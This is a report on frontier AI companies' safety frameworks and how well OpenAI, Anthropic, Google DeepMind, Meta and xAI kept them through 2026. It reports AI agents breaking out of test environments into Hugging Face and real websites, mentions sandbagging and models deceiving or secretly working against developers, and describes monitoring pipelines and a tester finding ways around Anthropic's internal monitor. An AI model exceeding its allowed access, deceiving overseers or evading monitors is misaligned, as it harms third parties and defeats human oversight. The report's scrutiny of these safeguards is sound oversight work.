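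For cybersecurity, OpenAI made the Critical level easier to reach. A model used to qualify if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", which hardly any system could ever demonstrate. Now it only has to do so in many well-protected critical systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) uses nearly the same description as the new wording to designate Astra as the company's first Critical model. Astra might still have qualified under the old wording, which had a second condition about carrying out novel attacks, but OpenAI could more easily have argued that it did not.

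OpenAI raised its critical threshold for AI research in 2025. Before that, a model reached the threshold if it could conduct AI research fully autonomously. OpenAI's example was finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of computing power. Since then, a model has had to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling of the rate of progress.

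OpenAI's second test is slow because the acceleration must last several months. In OpenAI's example, a model generation takes four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the old pace. If "several months" means four, the company could go through four generations before it had confirmed the acceleration. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator. The first test, a superhuman research agent, is supposed to give earlier warning, but OpenAI does not define "superhuman".

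### Categories OpenAI dropped

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it did not meet the new criteria for severe harm, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023, its critical level for persuasion had been a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its usage rules, which prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

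Those measures govern how people use a model after release, whereas under the first version of OpenAI's framework, a high rating for persuasion would have blocked release until safeguards were ready. OpenAI may be right that manipulation is mostly a problem for society as a whole, but its reason for dropping the category relied partly on a narrower definition of catastrophe. The 2023 threshold had covered severe harm to "many individuals", without requiring thousands of casualties.

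OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research categories, for which it promised further study but no full set of thresholds and safeguards. It argued that nobody can study nuclear weapons development properly without classified information, and that materials are hard to obtain. It added to the same list a model's ability to survive and copy itself, which would previously have made the model critical, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

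The later version did add one protection the first version lacked. If a model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully before the company uses it on a large scale internally. The other two categories do not trigger this requirement at the High level, even though a model very good at AI research would have many opportunities to sabotage the company's work.

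### The halt and the exception for competitors

For all three Critical thresholds, OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. This is firmer than the 2023 wording about a last resort. Read literally, it lets OpenAI resume development once it has described the safeguards and controls in a document. But a separate passage requires a Critical model to have sufficient safeguards during development, so OpenAI presumably has to build them as well.

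OpenAI put off setting its standard for the Critical level, much as Anthropic had done with ASL-4. In 2025 it said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It still cited the April 2025 framework when it designated Astra, so it had not made the update in time. This was more a missed plan than a broken promise, because OpenAI had only said it expected to make the update.

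The second version also added an escape clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

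Fortune summarised OpenAI's clause as a willingness to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause's conditions make it narrower than that, and narrower in one respect than the clause Anthropic had adopted in October 2024, which applied even if a competitor was only on track to pass a threshold. But having stronger safeguards than the other developer is a low standard if that developer has almost none. The clause therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's judgement that the total risk will barely rise, and that judgement is easy to reach once a dangerous model is already available.

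OpenAI also takes competitors into account in its ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what other developers have released and how they protect it. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of competitors without formally invoking the escape clause. It does not have to announce that this consideration has changed a decision, so outsiders would have difficulty telling when it had.

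Under its capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so it cannot call a model harmless just because last year's chatbots were nearly as helpful. This helps keep the thresholds from drifting upwards, but it applies only to the capability rating, and competitors' models can still influence the decision about safeguards.

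### A second framework for the law

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It defines serious harm much more broadly than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also brings back nuclear and radiological weapons and adds harmful manipulation, including election interference, roughly a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

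OpenAI has brought manipulation back into its policy, but this has changed little so far. The company describes its approach to the risk as exploratory, sets no levels for it and still thinks monitoring after release is the better remedy. Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control each have three tiers, and the upper two tiers for cyberattacks largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds.

The table compares the main promises in OpenAI's three documents.

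| Document | Limit on development | Limit on deployment | Exception for competitors | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | No further development above high risk with safeguards, except to improve safety | Medium risk or lower with safeguards | None | Independent auditors check the evaluations, as often as OpenAI's advisory group decides |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk | May lower safeguards, with conditions | If OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and good testers are available |
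| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | No explicit halt; OpenAI may approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable | No deployment above acceptable risk | None | OpenAI may ask for it |

The explicit promise to halt thus does not appear in the document OpenAI designates as its framework under California law. OpenAI says that the two frameworks together describe its practices, and that it will use the Preparedness Framework where that framework goes beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, as Williams and Freund point out. Companies have a reason to keep voluntary promises separate from compliance documents, since such promises are easier to revise and carry less legal risk. A strong commitment in one document may therefore not be enforceable by law.

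The legal framework is better in at least one respect, because OpenAI has to reassess it every twelve months and publish material changes, and its reasons for them, within 30 days.

### After the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's frameworks focused on models it was about to deploy, including some that only its own staff would use. In 2025, OpenAI said it would also apply the framework to a model still in development if its forecasts suggested a severe risk, but it had no rule covering every training run or test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, before any decision about release.

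OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. The press described this more strongly, as in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

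By then, OpenAI had introduced some new rules. It required stronger isolation for any task that runs model-written code, and arranged its networks so that breaking into one system should not be enough to reach the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which had focused on internal deployments and large reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards) and had not covered every run that used tools.

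In the new monitoring, detectors first examine a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a word or piece of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags the activity. In the most serious cases, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams, who should stop the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

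OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it watches. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools that involve models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. These rules are much more specific than a promise to sufficiently minimize risk, and an auditor could check the response times. However, OpenAI announced them in a blog post and described them as its current implementation.

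The revised framework took longer. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. It now believed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its stated aspiration was for this documentation to be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear companies make. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, organises its safeguards into three stages: research, internal use and external release.

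If OpenAI makes these safety cases mandatory, it will shift the burden of proof towards the developer, as Wasil wanted in 2023. In September it published initial guidelines, which it expected to change. They are not yet a substitute for a capability threshold with a required response.

OpenAI's 2023 framework made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for evaluations, forecasts and monthly reports to the leadership and board. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. The company disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

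Around the beginning of December, OpenAI called for common thresholds across the industry, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one, starting with proof that they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. It argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from suffering commercially. Anthropic gave much the same reason in February for no longer promising to stop alone, so the two companies now agree that the strictest limits should apply collectively.

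### More outside access, weaker wording

OpenAI's promises about outside review weakened with each document, from audits that "will" take place to advice that it "may" seek. Even so, on 16 November 2026 the company signed agreements giving access to four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

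Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

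In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi, 2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Altman had promised to match Anthropic's offer to embed evaluators and give them the same access as employees. OpenAI instead presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

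The four agreements give outsiders more than either version of the Preparedness Framework guaranteed. But they came after a serious incident and under political pressure, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to renew them.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, defined Critical Capability Levels. A model would reach one of these levels if it enabled an amateur to carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. DeepMind promised to make a plan for safeguards if tests gave an early warning, but it did not specify the required safeguards in advance.

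In February 2025, DeepMind added recommended security levels and a section on models that might deceive their developers. It also wrote that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's escape clause because it doesn't require a public announcement or safeguards stronger than a competitor's. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its policy, DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

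Meta's framework of February 2025 went much further than the policy Mowshowitz had criticised in 2023. Meta now said it would not release a high-risk model and would stop developing a critical one. But a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta describes, so a Meta model would not qualify if a competitor's model already offered the same help. Because the threshold itself included this comparison with competitors, Meta had less need for a separate escape clause.

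The framework xAI finished in August 2025 included numerical targets, which Campos had found missing from the early policies. For example, xAI aimed for its models to lie in fewer than half of the cases on a particular honesty test, and to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology. Outsiders can check such figures, which makes the promises easier to enforce, but a precise target can still be too easy. A model that lies just under half the time on a test is hardly trustworthy, and xAI did not show how either figure corresponds to an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

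### Did others follow Anthropic's retreat?

OpenAI's record does not support Williams and Freund's fear that other companies would use Anthropic's version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies. OpenAI's main retreat came in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's, and it still cited the same framework in September 2026. Since then it has added safeguards for training and given outsiders more access. Those changes followed the Hugging Face breach, which probably influenced OpenAI more than Anthropic's policy did.

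Competitors were already influencing these policies before version 3.0. By early 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each taken other developers' conduct into account in some way, and OpenAI acknowledged drawing on Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks for other parts of its own. Companies were learning from one another, as supporters had hoped in 2023, but they were also accepting the same kind of exception. OpenAI's example does not show whether the other ten companies loosened their policies after February 2026.

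### What independent gradings measure

METR's comparison lists the elements each framework contains and does not rank the companies. It is therefore useful for finding omissions, but it can put a strict halt in the same category as one that ends when the developer writes a new standard.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so the companies could have improved substantially by copying one another. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or clearly specified which capabilities would make it pause.

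Campos was one of the graders, and the method reflects his 2023 criticism. People who doubt that anyone can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe will give less weight to the missing figures. The low scores show that the frameworks fall far short of the method's standard, but not how much danger this adds.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their conduct as well as their written policies. In its two rounds of grading in 2025, no company received more than a C+ overall. Including conduct lets the grades reflect when a company does more than it promises, but it also makes them depend more on the panel's judgement and on what companies choose to disclose.

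OpenAI's record shows that grading only the text of a framework can mislead. Its written promises on outside review weakened while evaluators gained access, so a score based on the framework would have fallen as its practice improved. A detailed framework can also earn a high grade and still fail if the company ignores it or misses a danger. In July 2026, OpenAI had one of the industry's oldest frameworks, but it did not prevent the company's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

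## Did the companies follow the policies they had published?

The companies mostly followed the letter of their policies where outsiders can check. The clearest breaches on record are Anthropic's. Some of its 2024 evaluations did not meet its own requirements, and for eleven months its filters against biological weapons did not run on platforms that about 50,000 contractors used. Anthropic reported both failures itself, so the record probably makes it look worse than companies that disclose less. Most other disputes concern late documents or promises that a company rewrote before they took effect.

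The table compares each company's conduct with the policy text in force at the time. A breach of the spirit is conduct that the text allowed but that defeated the promise's purpose.

| Dispute | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations, 2024 | Late on timing, clear breach on method | One round finished three days late; some tests lacked techniques and a safety margin that the policy required |
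| Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 | Breach of the spirit | It withdrew the promise less than eight weeks before releasing a model under ASL-3 |
| The claim that Anthropic had no ASL-4 thresholds | Unfounded | The policy contained them |
| Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late compliance | The report came weeks after the public could use the model |
| Google's silence about outside testers | Breach of the spirit | It mentioned testers without identifying them, and did not answer reporters' questions |
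| OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card | Unfounded as a charge against its framework | The framework did not require a card for every model |
| xAI's safety framework | Late compliance | The final version came six months after the deadline |
| xAI's release of Grok 4 | Breach of the spirit | xAI released its most capable model with only a draft framework and no safety report |
| Anthropic's biological filters | Clear breach | The required safeguards did not cover the contractors, and nothing equivalent replaced them |
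| Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | Outsiders cannot settle it | Its models may have met the old wording but, in its view, do not meet the new one |
| Anthropic's security against staff at other companies | Outsiders cannot settle it | The facts about who can reach the weights are secret |

### Anthropic's evaluations in 2024

Anthropic's first policy required the company to evaluate its models every three months, use the best techniques it knew for drawing out their abilities, and leave the sixfold safety margin.

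In October 2024, when Anthropic replaced this policy, it announced the results of its first review of its compliance. The company's policy page lists four shortfalls. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late. It also changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although on one reading the policy required an update. Some tests did not let the model reason step by step or did not take the best of several attempts, both basic ways of getting better answers. Finally, the tests in one area, which Anthropic did not name, were not designed to establish the sixfold margin.

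Anthropic said that all this posed minimal risk and that the delay had given its teams time to improve the tests. It thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. It had promised to measure the margin, but it said that nobody could yet predict with confidence how much more scaling would make a model dangerous, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

Outsiders could hardly have discovered these shortfalls, because the report that recorded the weak tests was internal. They also cannot check whether the risk was as small as Anthropic says. The company's response is visible, however, and it dealt with three of the four problems at least partly by changing the policy. The revised policy allowed more time, removed the ambiguity about updates and acknowledged that the margin was hard to measure. For the fourth problem, the missing techniques, Anthropic described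 only a change in practice, saying that it now tracked such gaps systematically.

### The missing definition of ASL-4

Anthropic's 2023 policy stated its promise about ASL-4 in two ways. One passage committed the company to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and another committed it to define the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model. The first promise seems to cover safeguards, since an ASL is strictly a set of safeguards. The second covers only the dangerous capabilities and the tests that give warning of them.

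Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. The same day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the latest version of the policy did not define ASL-4, although Anthropic said it had ruled out the model needing ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but answered that the original promise had also covered detailed warning tests, which the policy still lacked.

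One critic repeated the charge online in a stronger form. An Anthropic employee called it false and named two ASL-4 thresholds the company had tested the model against, and the critic apologised. But the employee's list was partly wrong too, because one of them, AI R&D-4, required only ASL-3 security. The threshold that required ASL-4 security was AI R&D-5. For weapons, the policy said that Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 safeguards and would describe them in a future update.

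Anthropic had thresholds and had run tests, but most of the safeguards were undefined. It did not break the policy in force when it released Claude Opus 4, because version 2.1 had dropped the promise on 31 March. It may have broken the earlier policy, under which the promise applied once a model in training triggered the ASL-3 tests. Outsiders do not know whether Claude Opus 4 did so before 31 March. Anthropic also never established that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, only that it could not rule this out.

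The promise was meant to make Anthropic work out what the next level would require before it had a commercial reason to prefer an easy answer. Withdrawing it less than eight weeks before the release defeated that purpose. Anthropic recorded the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but its main page of updates listed only the replacement commitment. The spokesperson objected to the suggestion that the company could change its policy at any time, since changes need the board's approval. That requirement does make changes harder, but the public has no part in the decision.

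### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Google, OpenAI and xAI faced a simpler complaint in 2025, that they had released models without publishing what their safety tests had found.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March without a model card, its version of a system card. It had agreed in Seoul the year before to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in assessing its models. Two weeks after the release, Fortune (2025) reported that the card was still missing and that Google had not answered direct questions about whether it had given the model to American or British government testers. Google published a card in April. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April but did not name them in that card or in the technical reports it published by June.

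In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google maintained that it had kept its commitments, and told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute only after releasing it.

PauseAI, which published the letter, argued that Google had violated the spirit of its commitment to assess risks and explicitly violated its commitment to explain the role of outsiders. The explicit violation is harder to establish than PauseAI suggests. The Seoul text sets no deadline for an explanation and does not require a separate one for each model. The words "if at all" also allow a company to involve no outsiders, as long as it tells the public. But for months Google neither explained the role of outsiders nor said that it had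 involved none, and a reader of the card could not tell whether the testers were a government institute or a contractor. Google had labelled the March version experimental, but that is a weak excuse for a model that anyone could use.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not require a card for every release, so the charge that the company broke the framework is unfounded. It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its 2023 White House pledge to report on significant new models more powerful than the industry's frontier. GPT-4.1 fell outside the pledge if the frontier moves as models improve, because OpenAI had already released stronger reasoning models. If the frontier means the best models of 2023, OpenAI owed a report.

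That same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, as Obsolete notes. This was not a breach either, because the framework set no minimum time. The later complaint over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex differs because it relies on California's law.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft framework ready for the Paris deadline in February 2025. The draft applied only to future models, and xAI said it would revise it within three months. The final version came out on 20 August, more than three months after that second deadline.

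In July, when its safety framework was still a draft, xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests. Researchers at rival companies criticised this publicly, and an adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Nobody outside xAI could check this until it published a model card in August. The draft did not cover Grok 4, so xAI had no framework to break. But the companies had agreed in Seoul to set thresholds before more capable models arrived, and xAI released Grok 4 before setting its own.

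### Eleven months without biological filters

The classifiers that stop Claude from helping people build biological weapons are central to Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic first released a model with them in May 2025. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, reports that from then until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so finding a dangerous conversation later required going back to the raw transcripts.

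The policy let Anthropic relax its filters for trusted users if other controls gave equivalent protection. In its 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic had described a vetting process that would assess how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its work was. But outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers covered by Anthropic's lower weapons threshold. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them before April 2026.

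This was a clear breach, though apparently an accidental one. Version 2.2 of the policy was in force for about nine of the eleven months, and it required ASL-3 safeguards for models that Anthropic could not show to be far enough from the threshold. Version 3 also commits Anthropic to maintaining these protections, but it is more lenient about safeguards described in a Risk Report. Anthropic must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy deviations, so it could let a safeguard lapse and still comply with that rule by reporting the lapse.

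When Anthropic found the gap, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message the contractors and its own staff had sent on these platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 of the tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

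Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the risk in practice, partly because most of the conversations were short. That conclusion depends on how much the automated screening missed, which outsiders cannot check. The company also acknowledged that the discovery gave it more reason to think there were other unknown gaps. It had overlooked the contractor platforms in its February Risk Report, and it has raised that report's risk estimate from "very low" to "low".

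Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms in April 2026, when an outsider reported that contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, the contractors could reach Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the report.

### Disputes that depend on secret facts

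Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. The Next Web reports that, according to the August Risk Report, Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The published statements do not show whether the models would have met the old threshold, which required only significant help but for far more destructive weapons. Either way, Anthropic complied with its policy, because it had already changed the wording.

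In *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Anthropic and other leading companies will generally modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since rules that nobody can relax will have to be lax from the start. But he wants companies to need much stronger reasons than they do now, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold, and to make some real sacrifices to keep a rule even when they think it has become foolish.

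A dispute over whether Anthropic was meeting its ASL-3 security standard ended without agreement. A critic on LessWrong argued that it was not, because staff at other companies that handle Claude's weights might be able to steal them. Anthropic counted people with authorised access at those companies as sophisticated insiders, whom version 2.2 of its policy had excluded from the threats the standard covers. The critic thought hardly anyone would understand this from the policy. Outsiders would need to know who has access at each company to settle the matter, but publishing that would help thieves.

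In its first policy, Anthropic had promised to publish a fuller list of ASL-3 security measures after RAND released its report on model theft, which came out in May 2024. That October, Anthropic published non-binding descriptions of its plans, which included requiring a colleague's approval for anyone to access the model weights and planting fake weights to expose intruders. Readers could not tell from these descriptions which measures already worked.

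### Failures that no promise covered

In 2026, Claude models also broke into real websites during tests of their hacking skills. By Anthropic's own account, the earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Mowshowitz notes that the models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and that Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. The review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Members of Congress demanded details, then complained in a follow-up letter, published by Rep. Casar's office, that Anthropic was unwilling to provide information they had requested. They asked for a complete timeline and METR's full findings.

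Their complaint may be fair, but it doesn't show that Anthropic broke its policy, which has no specific rule about isolating tests from the internet. OpenAI's framework has no such rule either, so the same applies to the test behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Who checks inside the company

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves the Risk Reports with the chief executive, proposes changes to the policy, and interprets it where the wording is unclear. This lets the company correct a bad rule quickly, but it also gives the people who apply the rules a large part in writing them.

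Anthropic's employees can report possible violations anonymously. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the company must offer them a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer and, for complaints about that officer's conduct, a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all these reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell the board, and it "may" tell the public but does not have to. In March 2026 it published revised reporting rules that also let staff make informal inquiries about possible violations.

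Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. This may be the most useful internal rule for outsiders, because former employees can tell them about failures the company has not announced.

The board's independence depends partly on the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete, citing reporting by Time, writes that the trust was due to appoint three of five directors by November 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic's website still listed only four directors. Anthropic had not explained this when Obsolete's article came out.

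About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review would probably catch a late evaluation, but it does not cover whether the company's judgements were right. A reviewer who checked only that Anthropic had written and approved its February Risk Report on time might not have noticed that the report overlooked the contractor platforms. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the review.

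The Risk Reports have appeared on schedule so far. Anthropic published the first in February 2026. The second, 186 pages long, came out on 14 August, within the six months allowed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The third is due by mid-February 2027. The August report described Anthropic's models and safeguards as they stood on 15 July, 30 days earlier, the longest gap the policy allows.

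Anthropic has also begun to use its own models as reviewers. For the August report, it gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for omissions and misleading statements. The Next Web reports that the review described the section on misaligned AI as candid and largely faithful, but described one part as too reassuring. It also criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them. Such a review can find inconsistencies across more documents than a person could read in the same time, but it is weak evidence that Claude models are safe, because a Claude model produced it.

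### Outside evaluators

METR's reviews have covered more than procedure. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It examined the 11 February version, then a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to change the public text to match, and said it would publish another review if the final wording materially affected its opinions, which meant it could hold Anthropic to the changes it had seen in private.

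METR used the same method to review the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, and updated its review to cover changes that Anthropic planned to make. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) still finds Anthropic's argument inadequate. METR, an outside reviewer with private information, disagreed with Anthropic in public, which is better evidence of independence than any rule about conflicts of interest.

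But Anthropic did not have to act on the disagreement. METR published its review in May, more than two months after Anthropic issued the report, and the policy lets Anthropic decide whether to continue. When the second report came out, the trust had not used its new power to demand an outside review. Mowshowitz thought it should at least demand one for the next report. METR did review part of the second report in November, nearly three months after it was published.

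### The embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed evaluators who would have the same access as employees and so could find problems before a report comes out. METR had already done some similar work at Anthropic, where a METR staff member looked for ways around the system that monitors internal use of Claude. According to Mowshowitz, the tester found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

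Both companies have given outsiders more access since the pledges, but outsiders still cannot publish everything they learn. OpenAI's four agreements give evaluators less access than employees have, so the company has only partly fulfilled its pledge. Anthropic has let METR see a lot, but the published assessments do not show whether METR's staff could see everything an employee could.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also from September, provides for an outside auditor. OpenAI's four agreements do not obviously supply one, because they give evaluators research access to investigate particular questions about the models. An auditor would check whether the company kept its written commitments, including routine ones such as having filters switched on for every platform. The accord is voluntary, so a company that offered research access instead of an audit would face no legal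 penalty under it.

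## Has a safety framework ever delayed, restricted or stopped a model?

Safety frameworks have led companies to add safeguards before launching models, and in August 2026 OpenAI's framework contributed to a slowdown in training. But most stoppages that year either came after models got out of their test environments or were not clearly required by any framework. The table covers the main cases at Anthropic and OpenAI.

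| Case | What the company did | Trigger | Did its framework require this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic launched it with ASL-3 safeguards | A threshold it could not rule out | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI launched it with safeguards for High capability in biology | Threshold | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026 | Anthropic withheld general release for about four months | Separate judgement | No, because its policy had no threshold for hacking |
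| OpenAI's research, July and August 2026 | OpenAI stopped some work with tools, then paused some training for two weeks | Incident, and later a possible threshold as well | Not at first |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | OpenAI paused part of its development and limited access to its hacking abilities | Threshold, shortly after an incident | Yes, and possibly more than OpenAI did |
| Anthropic's riskier training and tests, announced August 2026 | Anthropic paused some training environments for several weeks | Incidents | No specific rule |
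| OpenAI's most capable models, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI paused training, evaluation and use with tools for 11 days | Incident | It required a review, but not clearly a stop |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI shelved a release planned for October | Results of its own safety tests | Possibly |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic delayed the start of training by at least six weeks | Separate judgement | No |

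### Safeguards that were ready at launch

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy required the safeguards when the need for them was in doubt.

Anthropic decided to work towards the AI Safety Level 3 standard even though Claude Sonnet 3.7, then its most recent model, did not require it, because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

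Two layers of classifiers guard against misuse. The first screens conversations as they happen and blocks help with weapons. The second is more powerful and searches past conversations for jailbreaks. The contractors' platforms lacked these classifiers for eleven months. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field.

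To protect the weights, Anthropic limited how much data could leave its systems (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). A large model's weights take up so much space that this limit makes them slow to copy. In a hypothetical example, a thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, but would need almost 116 days at a hundredth of that speed. Theft is still possible, but the company has much longer to notice it.

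Karnofsky, who advised on this work, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy pressured them to. Other departments, with different managers and priorities, then had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap, answer customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and get the cloud companies that also offer Claude to run them. Karnofsky thinks such a project would usually have failed because only some people cared about it, and that the policy made it a shared goal.

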